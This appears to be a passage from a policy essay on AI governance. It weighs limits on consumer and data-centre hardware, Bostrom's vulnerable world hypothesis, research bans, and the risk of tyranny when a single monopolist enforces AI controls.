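The closest comparison to limits on household devices is production limits on medicines. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for the ingredients of Adderall, a stimulant for attention disorders. Pharmacies began running short in 2022, although makers sold only about 70% of what their quotas allowed that year. Tradable permits might have helped, since companies could have sold allowances they couldn't use. The quotas also don't prevent misuse. Government surveys estimate that roughly 4 million Americans a year misuse prescription stimulants. A regulator can tolerate this much misuse of a medicine, but a monopolist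 that feared a single dangerous computer would want much stricter enforcement.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam raises a broader objection, quoted at length in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Naam thinks Plan A is well-intentioned but violates at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and against searches. He would prefer outside audits of AI companies and a society in which no one holds too much power. Mowshowitz replies that free countries already accept greater intrusions, such as income-tax reporting, and that it is unreasonable to compare limits on computing with the worst governments in history. This is a fair reply about inspecting data centres, but existing intrusions are a poor reason to let governments inspect home computers.

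Critics make a stronger argument about household devices. They say people use the same chips for AI, games and science, so nobody can restrict AI alone without checking what each chip is doing. Some also expect chipmakers to design chips just below any legal limit, and regulators to respond by widening the rules until they cover ordinary computers.

Whether limits on consumer hardware would require surveillance depends on the kind of restriction. A permit or a physical handicap needs no monitoring after the sale, but it affects every buyer, including those who never use AI. A software check can restrict AI training without affecting games, but somebody has to decide what counts as training and learn enough about each program to classify it. Plan A's permits therefore wouldn't create a surveillance state, but an enforcer trying to stop all dangerous use of home computers would probably have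 to monitor their owners.

### Stopping progress instead

Some people would rather stop AI hardware from improving than monitor its users. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes shutting down much of the industry that makes advanced AI hardware. It argues that consumers would lose little except AI if a decade of progress in AI chips were reversed, and that governments could do this because the key factories are in the United States and allied countries. But reversing more years of progress would be harder, China makes its own chips, and the gaming cards people already own would keep working.

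Members of the Plan A team have considered relying more on hardware limits. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version that restricts computing power more and algorithms less, which would be easier to enforce. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one supporter guessed that heavily restricting chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years on its own, because researchers would have less hardware for experiments.

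Another reader in the same discussion thought data-centre rules would fail if researchers could still publish an algorithm that made modest hardware sufficient. He proposed criminal penalties for sharing advanced AI research, citing American secrecy rules for radar and nuclear weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, replied that such penalties would have some benefits but would restrict speech and make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. He was open to them if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm.

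AI 2040 also describes an indefinite halt, Plan S, which would ban research into better algorithms. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the plan as making AI research as taboo as human cloning and slowing progress at least tenfold. For household devices, a research ban is the best alternative to monitoring, because it protects against hardware that people already own. It would restrict far fewer people than a rule for every computer owner, but more severely, since the police would have to judge what researchers may study and discuss. It might also fail if someone discovered a better algorithm in secret or in a country outside the ban.

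### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for much stronger policing is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few people among billions would have used one.

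Bostrom argues that civilisation in its present condition would probably not survive such a discovery, because states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, countries can't reliably cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. If the invention can't be prevented, the remaining protection is extremely effective policing, with enough global governance to apply it everywhere. His extreme example is a device that everyone must wear, with cameras and microphones monitored by AI for signs of danger.

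A gaming card that could produce superintelligence would be close to his example. Data-centre chips wouldn't justify such drastic measures, because inspectors can watch the buildings that house them.

Bostrom himself raises one of the main objections, that such a system would make tyranny easier even if its founders meant well. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government could make totalitarianism permanent, since no outside country would be left to compete with it or show people a better way to live. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last a thousand more.

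Another response is to strengthen defences. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours secure software, protection against pandemics and more resilient food supplies, because they would be worth having whether or not superintelligence arrives soon. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures are worthwhile but thinks they wouldn't be enough against superintelligence. If he is right, they can replace policing only while home computers are too weak to produce superintelligence.

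It's also uncertain whether anyone will ever invent a "black ball", a technology that destroys civilization by default. Buterin suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as a severe engineered pandemic or unemployment above 25%, that would make both sides more willing to slow AI down. Mowshowitz doubts that governments would keep such a promise, since they have ignored earlier warning signs. The agreement would also fail if the catastrophe came without an earlier warning.

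### When the enforcer is a monopolist

Plan A's defenders can partly answer the objection about tyranny by pointing out that its two main enforcers would watch each other. Each country would also build its new data centres within easy reach of its rival, so a country that broke the deal would risk losing its computing power. In a debate about the AI Futures Project's plan, one defender argued that transparency rules would help keep some of the governments involved democratic by preventing officials from using AI to seize power.

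A monopolist would have no such partner. Buterin considers a system that lets any one of a few parties halt everyone's AI much less dangerous than one that lets its controllers cut off their opponents while exempting themselves. A monopolist would need the second kind.

Limits on consumer hardware would be more dangerous if a monopolist controlled them, because it could sell permits to loyal companies and refuse them to critics. If it also controlled which programs could run, it could block encrypted messaging as well as AI training. Apple has similar control over iPhone software, and in 2017 it removed apps for evading internet censorship from its Chinese store to comply with the government's rules.

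Weak home computers would also make people depend on the monopolist's AI. People who run a model at home can keep their conversations private, but a company that provides AI online can read its users' conversations. Alexander describes a case in which about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user's violent messages to the police. Plan A would require consumer AI services to store no conversations, but if a monopolist promised the same, nobody outside it could check that it kept the promise.

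AI 2040's Plan B comes close to this situation. According to Hamamoto, the United States merges its leading AI projects under the president's ultimate control and sabotages China's. Other countries ask how they can verify that America is obeying its own rules and get no satisfactory answer. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI and moving closer to war. AI 2040 warns that a government could easily carry out the sabotage without the safety work that is supposed to justify it.

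Scher and colleagues concede that even their treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the current race creates more. That defence is weaker for a monopolist, because a monopoly would deliberately concentrate power, which is one of the dangers of the race.

The public might also be unable to undo the limits quickly. If only restricted chips were sold for ten years, most working consumer devices would contain them, and replacing those devices would take years even if a new government repealed the rules.

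Published caps, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and independent courts could reduce the danger. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must approve its use and officials see only the information they need. A company or government could accept some of these safeguards and still lead in AI. But protecting people from a monopolist that ignored its own rules would require an outside party with the power to stop the monopolist's AI, which would end the monopolist's exclusive control.
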